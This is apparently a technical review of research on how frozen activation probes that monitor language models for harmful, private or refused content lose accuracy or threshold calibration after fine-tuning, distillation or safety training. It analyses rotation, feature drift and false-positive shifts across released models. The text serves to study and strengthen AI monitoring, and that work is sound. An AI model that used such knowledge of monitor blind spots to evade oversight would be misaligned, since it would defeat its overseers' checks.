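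(h′ − h) + [f′(h′) − f(h′)] + [f(h′) − f(h)]

The first term is movement from earlier blocks, which the residual stream carries forward. The second is the direct effect of this block's new weights. The third arises because the old weights give a different output when their input changes, so a block can add to the movement even if it has no adapter.

In a typical block, two of the seven adapted matrices write to the residual stream. Their adapters can add 32 new directions per block, or up to 640 after 20 blocks. The other five adapters change the inputs to those two matrices, and the original weights can turn those changes into movement in many more directions. The adapters' rank therefore does little to limit where an activation can end up at layer 20.

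The total shift in a prompt's score depends heavily on whether the blocks push it in the same direction. If each of 20 blocks moved the score by 0.1 in the same direction, the total would be 2. With random signs, it would typically be about 0.45. Rounding errors are closer to the random case, while adapters trained together on one objective are closer to the same-direction case. Later blocks can also undo some of the shift, which may be why Duan's probes didn't get steadily worse with depth.

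Even a rank-1 adapter could change the probe's score by any amount, depending on the adapter's scale, if the single column of its B matrix pointed along the probe's direction.

### What a rotation costs

The cost of a rotation is easiest to calculate if each group of prompts forms a round cloud, normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. The best linear probe then reads along the line between the two averages. If an update rotates that line by an angle θ and the probe stays fixed, only g cos θ of the gap still lies along w. The spread along w stays the same because the clouds are round. The AUC therefore becomes

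AUC = Φ(d′ cos θ / √2)

where d′ is the separation before the rotation. An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.33. A rotation of 30° leaves 87% of that separation and an AUC of about 0.92, while 60° leaves half of it and an AUC of about 0.79. At 90° the probe is guessing.

Small rotations have almost no effect on AUC because the cosine changes slowly near 0°. A 10° rotation lowers this probe's AUC by only 0.003. A rotation of about 39° would cause a big drop, as Duan defines it, and one of about 71° would cause an operational failure.

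If rotation alone caused the median losses in Duan's benchmark, the formula implies that the separating direction rotated by about 47° for privacy, 28° for harmfulness and for high-stakes prompts, and 23° for refusal-compliance. The angles for adapters alone would be larger, since the medians include quantization, which does little damage. But Duan didn't measure any angles, and a wider spread of scores within each group could equally be the cause. For privacy probes, a 46% wider spread would produce the same median loss.

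### Testing the formula on real rotations

Tsatsos did measure angles, in the base models and successors whose frozen probes kept nearly all their AUC. For each model, Tsatsos defined the safety direction as the average activation on XSTest's unsafe prompts minus the average on its safe prompts. Before comparing two models, Tsatsos divided both sets of activations by the base model's standard deviations, because otherwise a few coordinates with very large values dominate the angle. Without this scaling, the cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 within a single model family, depending on which prompts Tsatsos left out.

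The next table compares how much separation the frozen probe kept with how much cos θ predicts it would keep. Both are percentages of the separation achieved by a probe refit on the successor.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Predicted share | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 34.9° | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 35.1° | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 31.2° | 86% | 92% |
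| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 30.5° | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 83% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 96% | 99% |

The formula was too pessimistic for all four distilled models, by 6 to 16 percentage points. For the instruction-tuned models, it was wrong in both directions. The data are too noisy to support further conclusions. Each share has a nominal margin of error of 8 to 19 points, and the apparent pattern under distillation (p = 0.035), which Tsatsos calls exploratory, depends on only four averages.

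Varshney showed that sampling noise can make an unchanged direction look rotated, but noise is unlikely to explain the angles. Tsatsos corrected the cosines for distilled models by comparing random halves of the prompts, and the correction changed them by at most 0.03.

One reason the formula can fail is that real clouds aren't round. Suppose the group averages are 2 apart along one coordinate, with a spread of 1, and the separating direction then rotates by 30° towards a second, independent coordinate. The gap is now 1.73 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. A frozen probe that reads only the first has a d′ of 1.73. How much better a refit probe can do depends on the spread along the second coordinate:

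- With a spread of 1, it reaches 2.00, and the frozen probe keeps 87% of that, as the formula predicts.
- With a spread of 3, the second coordinate is too noisy to help much. The refit probe reaches 1.76, and the frozen one keeps 98%.
- With a spread of 0.5, the second coordinate is very informative. The refit probe reaches 2.65, and the frozen one keeps only 65%.

The same angle can therefore come with almost no loss relative to refitting, or with a serious loss. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation in the distilled models was perpendicular to w, so it didn't affect the probe's output.

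Comparing the probes' weight vectors would have been even more misleading. The cosine similarity between the frozen probe and the one refit on the distilled model was only 0.67 to 0.77, which would have suggested a much larger loss than Tsatsos found. Two probes can have quite different weights and still rank prompts similarly, and Tsatsos didn't measure how much two probes trained on the same model would differ.

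### Did training target the safety direction?

Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety to test whether the rotation of 30° to 35° meant that distillation had specifically changed how the models represent harm. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three separated prompts by whether they began with "How", whether they contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether they were longer than the median.

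The control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. In three model families the safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions from all 35 group splits, and in the fourth slightly less, but the differences were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation on general reasoning data seems to have changed the whole representation, including the part the probe used.

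A safety or privacy adapter could behave differently because its training examples focus on the property the probe monitors. In Duan's benchmark, harmfulness probes lost accuracy mainly after safety training, which is consistent with a more targeted change. Running the same 38 controls on Duan's adapters would show whether the safety direction moved more than other directions.

### Stretching as well as rotation

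The preprint *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A rigid rotation of the whole activation space, which preserves all distances and angles between activations, explained only part of this drop. The experiments used small models, of at most 160 million parameters, and continued to train all their weights instead of adding adapters.

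Dingeto then tried to restore the probes' accuracy by mapping the new activations back to the old ones. A general linear map with an offset restored it fully. A pure rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, and corrections of rank 1 or 4 recovered almost none. Recovering nearly all of it required corrections of rank 16 to 64 that could also stretch and skew the space.

This breakdown covers three pairs of models, but two pairs compare models trained from different random seeds, not the same model before and after an update. It is still useful evidence that staleness can involve changes in many directions at once. A linear map was enough, which also shows that the information was still there.

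Leask and Al Moubayed reach a compatible but more cautious conclusion about probes moved from base to fine-tuned models. They report that in some cases poor transfer is partly due to simple transformations of the subspaces that hold the relevant information, and the representation's structure changes less than other methods suggest. They write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. Recomputing those activations on the updated model should cancel a shared rotation, much as re-encoding the anchors does for Bakker and Louizos's probes.

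### Did the information move or disappear?

Refitting is the usual test. The share of the lost AUC that a refit probe regains, called the recovery fraction, is

(refit AUC − frozen AUC) / (original AUC − frozen AUC)

For example, if AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.75 and refitting brings it back to 0.84, the recovery fraction is 0.9. Duan takes the median recovery of 0.981 across 42 cells as a sign of drift, not erasure. But the preprint doesn't give the range, and the median would barely change if a few cells had lost information.

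A separate experiment found a much smaller recovery. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026, also a preprint) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Each prompt lists several names, each paired with a task, then adds distracting words and asks for the task that belongs to one of the names. The probe has to identify that task from the activation at the last token.

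| | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.150 |
| Probe refit at each checkpoint | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.072 |

Refitting recovered only about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that these figures don't separate rotation from loss of information. A refit linear probe can do worse because the information is gone, because the model now encodes it nonlinearly, or because there are too few training examples to find it. The preprint also reports that a refit probe showed no detectable trend during this kind of training, and it doesn't reconcile the two results. The partial recovery is weak evidence that information disappeared, though it shows that refitting may not restore everything.

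Post-training can also make information easier for a probe to read. In the same preprint, probe accuracy on this kind of task rose from 0.787 in the base OLMo-2-7B to 0.953 in its first instruction-tuned version. In Tsatsos's data, the separation available to a refit probe, converted to d′, grew by about 30% after instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-14B. The frozen probe missed an eighth of the new total, but this loss was smaller than the gain from tuning.

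Dingeto provides a clearer example of activations losing information, from an unusual kind of training that pushed them towards reconstructions of themselves. New probes failed along with old ones, so no realignment could have helped, yet the model predicted text as well as before. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such objective, but the example shows that good text prediction doesn't guarantee that the activations still contain the information a monitor needs.

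Even a successfully refit probe may rely on different cues from the old one. If an update erased a subtle representation of harm, the refit probe could recover some of the lost performance by detecting alarming words.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, on sequences generated by known rules. It fits the probe only on inputs that follow the rules kept in fine-tuning, then tests it on inputs that follow the deleted rules. The probe can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted cases the same way as the kept ones. A comparable test for a harmfulness monitor would refit the probe on some kinds of harmful request and test it on others that the model handles differently because of the adapter.

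### The same features on different prompts

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Feature Drift* for how a direction can rotate while the model keeps the information. They propose that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones. They trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them to the chat versions.

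The autoencoders' old features still described the new activations well. The variation they failed to reproduce rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary documents to chats, and by only another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. Yet the activations often differed between the two models. On identical text, their cosine similarity was below 0.9 for 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth.

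For those tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in at least one, and got 0.1 to 0.5. Each autoencoder keeps 100 features active at a time, so the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them. In the chat model, the same token activated a different selection from the same set of features.

A change in feature strengths would affect a frozen probe directly. If an activation is a sum of features, each with a strength a and a direction v, then the score of a probe with weights w is the sum of the terms a(w · v) plus a fixed offset. Training the probe fixes how much each feature counts, but updating the model can change the strengths. Suppose harmful prompts used to activate a feature that adds 2 to the score, and after fine-tuning they activate a different one that adds only 0.1. The score falls by 1.9, even though both features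 still exist and their directions haven't changed. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts has rotated towards the second feature, and a refit probe would give that feature more weight.

Galichin and colleagues found a change of this kind for harmful requests in Gemma-2-2B. For both the base model and the chat model, they listed the 64 features that harmful instructions activated most strongly relative to harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They also built an approximate refusal direction from each list and removed it from the chat model's activations. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features reduced it only to about 70%. The chat model's features were therefore more closely connected to its behavior,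 as well as to what an observer could read from its activations.

The prompt format could account for some of the difference between the lists. The chat model's activations came from the last token of its template, while the base model's came from a line break after the instruction. Galichin and colleagues also studied the change from base to chat model, not LoRA, and didn't test a frozen harmfulness probe. Feature drift is a plausible explanation for why Duan's probes failed while refit probes succeeded, but nobody has shown that it was the cause in those models.

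### Which weights are responsible?

No study has traced which adapted weights move which probe direction. Duan acknowledges that the benchmark is behavioural and does not show which internal directions move.

The nearest evidence concerns activations in general. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) starts from a single matrix with y = Wx. Adding δ to the weight that connects input j to output i changes that output by δxⱼ, regardless of the weight's original size. The same change therefore has a larger effect where the input is usually active. In the trained transformers the study measured, attention accounted for the largest share of the changes in the tracked inputs, so the attention adapters are a reasonable place to look first. However, drift in those inputs is not the same as movement along the probe direction w.

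*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) limits how far fine-tuning rotates the dominant output directions of the pretrained weight matrices. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this kept average activations closer to the original model's than ordinary fine-tuning did. The comparison covers only average activations, not probe performance. If a frozen probe also held up better, rotation of the weights would be a likely cause of staleness.

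LoRA should make the missing experiment fairly easy, because a researcher can switch off the adapter on one matrix at a time and recompute w · (m₁ − m₀), the change in the gap between the two groups' average scores. If switching off an adapter changes this value a lot, that adapter matters to the probe. The researcher would also have to switch off adapters in groups, because each one changes the inputs to later blocks, so their separate effects wouldn't add up exactly.

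## Can a probe fail while its AUC stays the same?

Yes, because AUC doesn't measure how a probe performs at the threshold it is deployed with. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but more harmful and benign prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim found such failures in released models. In 10 of their 18 tests, an update at least doubled the share of benign prompts that a frozen probe flagged, and in another it cut that share by more than half. Yet AUC hardly changed in any of the 18, and none of the probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria.

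### How a small shift breaks a threshold

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 then flags 1% of benign prompts. If scores on harmful prompts are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation and a mean of 2.326, the probe flags half of the harmful prompts and has an AUC of 0.95. The table shows what happens when an update changes the scores but the threshold stays at 2.326.

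| Change to every score | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 0.95 |
| Add 1 | 9.2% | 84% | 0.95 |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 1 | 13.5% | 89% | 0.95 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.04% | 16% | 0.95 |

None of these changes alters the order of the prompts, so AUC can't move.

A strict threshold is sensitive to small changes in the benign scores because it lies far in their tail, where many more benign prompts score just below it than above it. A 1% false-positive rate doubles if the benign scores shift up by only 0.27 standard deviations, or if their spread increases by 13% without any shift.

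Varshney shows the same effect on artificial data. Shifting all the scores left AUC unchanged to within machine precision, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, not much better than guessing. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When Varshney instead weakened the signal relative to the noise, AUC changed by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17–37%. A stable AUC therefore rules out a weaker signal but not a shift in the scores.

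### Eighteen tests on released models

For each of their 16 pairs of public checkpoints, Shire and Kim trained a harmfulness probe on the earlier model and set its threshold to flag 1% of benign calibration prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the later model. They tested two of the pairs on two datasets each, which makes 18 tests.

Shire and Kim's main measure is the share of held-out benign prompts that the probe flags after the update, divided by the share it flagged before. They say the probe fails closed if this ratio is 2 or more, because it raises too many false alarms, and fails open if the ratio is 0.5 or less, because it has become too permissive. A 1% threshold depends on a few high-scoring prompts, so they split the benign prompts into calibration and test sets in 1,000 different ways and averaged the ratios.

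Every update in the first phase starts from a base model. Both models in a pair received the prompts as raw text. Duan's harmfulness probes use the WildGuardMix dataset, and Aegis 2.0 is another publicly available safety dataset.

| First-phase update | Dataset | Benign rate, after ÷ before | Share of harmful prompts flagged | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | −0.0058 |
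| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 9.5 | 0.713 → 0.894 | −0.0039 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | +0.0014 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.420 → 0.541 | +0.0048 |
| Llama-3-8B, base to instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.1 | 0.696 → 0.798 | +0.0050 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.411 → 0.535 | +0.0042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | +0.0040 |
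| OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.380 → 0.570 | +0.0043 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | −0.0002 |

The probe flagged too much in eight of the nine tests. In the worst case, Mistral-7B v0.1 on Aegis 2.0, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is higher than 15 because it averages the ratios from separate splits.)

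At these rates, a service with a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, would get about 10,000 false alarms a day before the update and 151,000 after it. The share of alarms that were genuine would fall from about one in 26 to one in 192. The probe also flags twice as many harmful prompts after the update, but only because it flags more prompts of both kinds. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of benign prompts, it detected 35.1% of harmful ones, slightly below the original 39.6%.

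The second phase mostly covers updates to models that already had some instruction training. SFT (supervised fine-tuning) trains a model on example answers, and DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 3 from Llama 3.1. All nine tests use WildGuardMix.

| Second-phase update | Benign rate, after ÷ before | Share of harmful prompts flagged | Change in AUC |
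|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | −0.0043 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.25 | 0.773 → 0.839 | −0.0006 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 0.743 → 0.697 | −0.0040 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 0.732 → 0.741 | −0.0010 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 0.710 → 0.898 | +0.0030 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 0.829 → 0.837 | +0.0004 |
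| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | 1.06 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.0000 |
| Tülu 3 8B, SFT to DPO | 0.78 | 0.825 → 0.778 | −0.0007 |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO to final | 0.91 | 0.828 → 0.814 | −0.0001 |

Only two of these probes flagged too much. One flagged too little, which is more worrying. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from v0.1 to v0.2, the number of harmful prompts the frozen probe missed rose from 262 to 635 in every 1,000. The probe also raised almost no false alarms, so a team that judged it by complaints from legitimate users would have thought it had improved.

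Some probes fail by a large margin, but the total number of failures is less certain. Shire and Kim chose the cutoffs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first scores, and in four of the ten tests with too many false alarms, the 95% range of ratios across splits includes 2. The other six and the Mistral-7B-Instruct failure are well past the cutoffs. Hardware is an unlikely cause, because running the same Mistral-7B weights on another type of GPU changed the false-positive rate by at most 0.3%.

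All of these results come from the layer with the best AUC before the update. Choosing another layer wouldn't reliably have helped, because the worst layer in each first-phase test had a ratio between 3.3 and 53.9. The layers that lost the most AUC weren't consistently the ones where the threshold failed. The correlation between AUC loss and threshold failure was 0.37, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.67.

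Compression may cause the same problem. Shire and Kim report that *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* (2026), an anonymous submission, found that a frozen probe flagged fewer prompts at a fixed threshold after pruning removed two of every four weights in the model.

### Prompts that only sound unsafe

The extra false alarms can be concentrated in particular kinds of benign prompt. Shire and Kim also applied their probes to XSTest's 250 safe prompts. After instruction tuning, the probe at layer 16 of Mistral-7B v0.1 flagged 48.0% of these prompts, up from 5.3%, and 90.1% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, up from 41.7%. Of the seven updates examined this way, this one had the largest rise in the middle of the network. At layer 12, which a developer would have chosen, the rate on safe prompts rose by an even larger factor, 13.5.

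A probe can stay close to its target false-positive rate on ordinary benign prompts and still flag many more of XSTest's safe prompts. Between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, the false-positive rate rose by only 17% on WildGuardMix but by a factor of 2.2 on XSTest's safe prompts. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, it rose by 3% on WildGuardMix and by a factor of 2.4 on XSTest, although that update also changed the default system text. Testing only on ordinary benign prompts would have missed both XSTest increases.

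The Mistral-7B-Instruct update again had the opposite effect. The probe flagged about a quarter as many safe XSTest prompts as before, but the share of unsafe prompts it flagged also fell, from 47.3% to 16.1%. In the four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tülu 3, the share of safe prompts flagged rose by at most 14%.

Tsatsos found a similar weakness in probes whose AUC had held up well. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The probes used logistic regression's default threshold, which isn't set to give any particular false-positive rate. Shire and Kim note that the share of these prompts flagged was higher on the distilled models than on their base models.

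### Does a less strict threshold help?

A developer who can tolerate more false alarms could set the threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, which puts it at 1.645 in the normal example. Adding 1 to every score would then raise the flagged share to 26%, which is 5.2 times the target, compared with 9.2 times for the 1% threshold. However, the shift would add more false alarms at the 5% threshold, raising the flagged share by 21 percentage points instead of 8.

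Shire and Kim's results follow this pattern. With a 5% target, six of the 18 probes failed instead of 11. Five flagged too much and one too little. The five that no longer failed had false-positive rates of 2.1 to 3.2 times the stricter target and 1.6 to 1.8 times the looser one, so they were within the cutoff but still well above target. For Mistral-7B v0.1 on Aegis 2.0, the ratio fell from 17.4 to 5.2, but at the 5% target the probe flagged roughly a quarter of benign prompts.

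The looser 5% target looks worse in a second test. Because a threshold is set on a limited sample, it won't flag exactly the intended share of new prompts. With 1,000 calibration prompts and a target share p, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/1,000) is 31% of the target when p is 1% and 14% when p is 5%. The test therefore checks whether a frozen threshold misses its target by more after the update than before.

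With a 1% target, it did so clearly in only two of the seven updates tested on Aegis 2.0, compared with six with a 5% target. If a threshold set for 1% happens to be too strict, the false-positive rate can triple and still end up close to 1%, which makes damage harder to establish. Smaller sampling error at 5% doesn't fully explain the difference, and Shire and Kim say they don't know what does.

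### The mean and spread of benign scores

Most of the change in the false-positive rate comes from two simple changes in the benign scores, in their mean and in their standard deviation. Shire and Kim test this with what they call a two-moment model. It converts each benign prompt's old score x into

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The modelled false-positive rate is the share of converted scores at or above the old threshold. Harmful prompts play no part, because the false-positive rate depends only on benign ones.

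In the earlier example, μ₀ = 0, σ₀ = 1, μ₁ = 1 and σ₁ = 1.2. A benign prompt that used to score 1.2 gets a converted score of 2.44, which is above the threshold of 2.326. Every benign prompt that used to score above about 1.105 also crosses the threshold. If the scores are normal, that is 13.5% of benign prompts. The method also works for scores that aren't normal, because it counts the converted scores and so keeps the shape of the original distribution.

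The table gives the share of tests in which the modelled change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. The "mean only" version keeps the old standard deviation. "Moved" means the actual rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The tests include layers other than the selected one.

| Tests | Mean and spread | Mean only |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, the 120 that moved | 0.858 | 0.267 |
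| Second phase, all 63 | 0.905 | 0.730 |
| Second phase, the 22 that moved | 0.773 | 0.409 |

The 0.905 is the most carefully tested figure, because Shire and Kim recorded the prediction in their repository before they had any second-phase evaluation scores. But it overstates how well the model predicts, because in 41 of the 63 tests (65%) the rate barely changed, and a guess of "no change" would have been within a factor of 1.5. The other 22 tests are harder. The model was right in 17 of them, compared with nine for a shift alone, and its median error across the 22 was about 20%.

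The spread matters because the threshold is so far from the mean. Shire and Kim also describe an anonymous submission, *Rankings survive, scales drift* (2026), on probes that predict errors in models that process images and text. It found that post-training mostly shifts those probes' scores. For the harmfulness probes that Shire and Kim tested, a shift alone is not enough to explain the results.

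The statistical model can explain a change after it has happened but can't forecast one, because it requires the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores on the updated model. In these tests, both were calculated from the same benign prompts used to measure the actual rate.

### Why did the first phase have more failures?

The two phases differ in several ways, so the gap between eight failures and three can't be attributed to the kind of update alone. In the first phase, updates started from base models, and the instruct models read raw text instead of their usual chat templates. In the second phase, instruct models received prompts in those templates, and the probes averaged activations over the user's message only.

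Some evidence suggests that the kind of update matters. The largest increase in the false-positive rate in the second phase came from the only update to a base model, OLMo-2. Similarly, in the anonymous study of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, thresholds drifted less after updates to post-trained models. But instruction tuning can't be the only cause, because the false-positive rate also tripled between the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

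The input format could also explain part of the gap. Both second-phase probes that flagged too much received different text after the update. OLMo-2's input changed from raw text to a chat template, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's input gained a default system message. In the six second-phase updates that left the input unchanged, only Mistral-7B-Instruct's probe failed, by flagging too little.

Five of the 16 updates also changed the model's configuration, usually the position settings, which affect how the model represents the distance between tokens. These changes can't explain the failures in general, because eight of the 11 occurred without them. They may still have contributed to the Mistral-7B-Instruct failure, since v0.2 changed both the position settings and how far back the model can attend. However, in an additional test, the base model Mistral-7B had the same configuration changes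 between v0.1 and v0.2, and the false-positive rate at the selected layer rose by only 1%. The configuration changes alone are therefore unlikely to have caused the failure, although the two updates also changed the weights in different ways.

Even the direction of the error can depend on how the developer builds the probe. When Shire and Kim used the last position of the prompt instead of the average over the user's message, none of the second-phase probes flagged too much, and three flagged too little. For the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ratio changed from 2.25, which means the probe flagged too much, to 0.495, which means it flagged too little. They also chose the layer and the weight penalty again for this comparison, so the token position may not fully explain the change.

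## Do the kind and amount of fine-tuning matter?

The kind of fine-tuning matters a great deal, at least for a harmfulness probe, but the amount doesn't reliably predict the damage. In Shire and Kim's controlled LoRA runs, safety training miscalibrated a frozen threshold much more than general instruction training did, and 25 training steps did more damage than 400. When a base model is turned into a chat model in several stages, the first stage seems to do most of the damage.

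### Three datasets, three lengths of training

Shire and Kim started from the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 and a frozen probe for the harmful prompts in Aegis 2.0. They trained adapters on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions, and on HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets meant to make models safer. Every adapter had rank 16, covered the attention and feed-forward matrices, and used the same learning rate. Training lasted 25, 100 or 400 steps. Each step used 16 examples, so the shortest runs used about 400 examples and the longest used 6,400.

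Shire and Kim measure the damage at each layer by dividing the false-positive rate by its 1% target and taking the absolute value of the natural logarithm. They then average over 17 layers. A rate three times too high or too low scores 1.10. After 25 steps of fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average was 2.34, so the false-positive rate at a typical layer was wrong by a factor of about ten (e^2.34 ≈ 10.4). That would mean flagging about 10% of benign prompts instead of 1%. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate was 21%.

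The table gives this error for each run, with the corresponding factor in brackets. The last entry is a 95% range over different splits of the benign prompts.

| Training data | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.446 (1.6) | 0.311 (1.4) | 0.381 (1.5) |
| HH-harmless | 2.613 (13.6) | 1.901 (6.7) | 1.815 (6.1) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 2.340 (10.4) | 1.529 (4.6) | 1.59–2.06 (4.9–7.8) |

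At the same number of steps, the error after safety training was 5.4 to 7.0 times the error after Alpaca. Even this understates the contrast, because a threshold misses its target slightly without any update. Shire and Kim set the threshold on 1,000 benign prompts and tested it on 2,000 others, so sampling alone gives the false-positive rate a standard error of

√(0.01 × 0.99/1,000 + 0.01 × 0.99/2,000) = 0.0039

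or 39% of the target. That corresponds to an average error of roughly 0.31, which is what the Alpaca adapter produced after 100 steps. The Alpaca adapters therefore hardly disturbed the threshold. Across their 51 combinations of layer and training length, the false-positive rate doubled or halved in fewer than two on average.

Each dataset had one random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. For HH-harmless, Shire and Kim removed training examples whose opening prompt appeared in their test data, but they missed test prompts that appeared later in a conversation. By step 400, the adapter had trained on 763 of the prompts used to build and test the probe. This overlap probably doesn't explain the damage, which was greatest at 25 steps, when the adapter had seen only 55 of these prompts. HH-harmless also remained more damaging than Alpaca after Shire and Kim dropped the overlapping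 prompts from the evaluation. PKU-SafeRLHF had no such overlap, so its comparison with Alpaca avoids this problem.

That contrast doesn't show why safety data damages the probes. PKU-SafeRLHF trains a model to respond safely, but it also covers many dangerous subjects, which Alpaca mostly lacks. Training an adapter to answer the same dangerous prompts helpfully would separate the two explanations. If that adapter did as much damage, the subject of the prompts would matter more than whether the model was trained to respond safely.

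The finding fits Duan's benchmark, where harmfulness probes lost accuracy mainly after safety training. Fine-tuning on general instruction data can still degrade some probes, since Duan's privacy probes lost accuracy after every kind of adapter.

AUC fell much less in Shire and Kim's runs than in Duan's. At the layer they had selected, the median change over the nine runs was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 for Duan's LoRA cells. The worst change was −0.047, after 25 steps on HH-harmless, just short of a big drop. Shire and Kim say they can't explain the gap between the studies, because the two differ in model, data and task as well as in the amount of training.

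### More training did not mean more damage

Before scoring the runs, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that damage would not decrease as training went from 25 to 100 to 400 steps. It was wrong for all three datasets. A second prediction, that the loss of AUC would grow with training, was also wrong.

Very little training can therefore change a probe's output substantially. At layer 12, 25 training steps on HH-harmless raised the share of harmful prompts flagged by 37.5 percentage points, compared with 39.5 points for Mistral's own instruction tuning of the same base model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, 25 steps raised it by 27.4 points. False alarms rose too, so these increases don't mean the probe became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

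Bakker and Louizos's results on refusal training also show no simple relation between the amount of fine-tuning and the loss in AUC. When they doubled the number of examples from 256 to 512, ordinary probes lost less AUC after LoRA on both models, but slightly more after QLoRA. The average loss over all four comparisons fell from 0.080 to 0.072.

All of these runs are short, however, and damage may still build up over longer training. Dingeto's probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps, though in small models with all weights trainable. The Mistral runs show that a developer can't skip the check just because an adapter was trained only briefly, but they don't show that long training is safer.

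### How a nearly orthogonal shift moves the threshold

Shire and Kim also measured how far and in what direction each adapter moved the average benign activation at layer 12. They measured this movement in the probe's standardised coordinates and compared its direction with the weight vector w by cosine similarity. Only the part of the movement along w changes the average benign score, and it equals the length of the movement multiplied by this cosine. The fifth column below gives that product, calculated from their averages. The last column gives the rise in the share of harmful prompts flagged, in percentage points.

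| Training data | Steps | Length of movement | Cosine with w | Movement along w | Rise in harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 | 3.9 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.0014 | −0.02 | 3.4 |
| Alpaca | 400 | 16.1 | −0.0030 | −0.05 | 2.9 |
| HH-harmless | 25 | 59.0 | 0.0592 | 3.49 | 37.5 |
| HH-harmless | 100 | 27.2 | 0.0486 | 1.32 | 22.0 |
| HH-harmless | 400 | 23.3 | 0.0565 | 1.32 | 21.3 |
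| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.0408 | 2.09 | 27.4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.0352 | 0.78 | 10.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 400 | 25.1 | 0.0460 | 1.16 | 19.0 |

The safety adapters' cosines of 0.035 to 0.059 are unusually large for a space of 4,096 dimensions, while Alpaca's are no larger than chance would give. Almost any two directions in such a space are nearly at right angles. The cosine between w and a random direction has an average size of √(2/(4,096π)), or about 0.012, and its size exceeds 0.035 only about one time in forty. Every movement is still nearly at right angles to the probe. A cosine of 0.0408, for example, corresponds to an angle of 87.7°.

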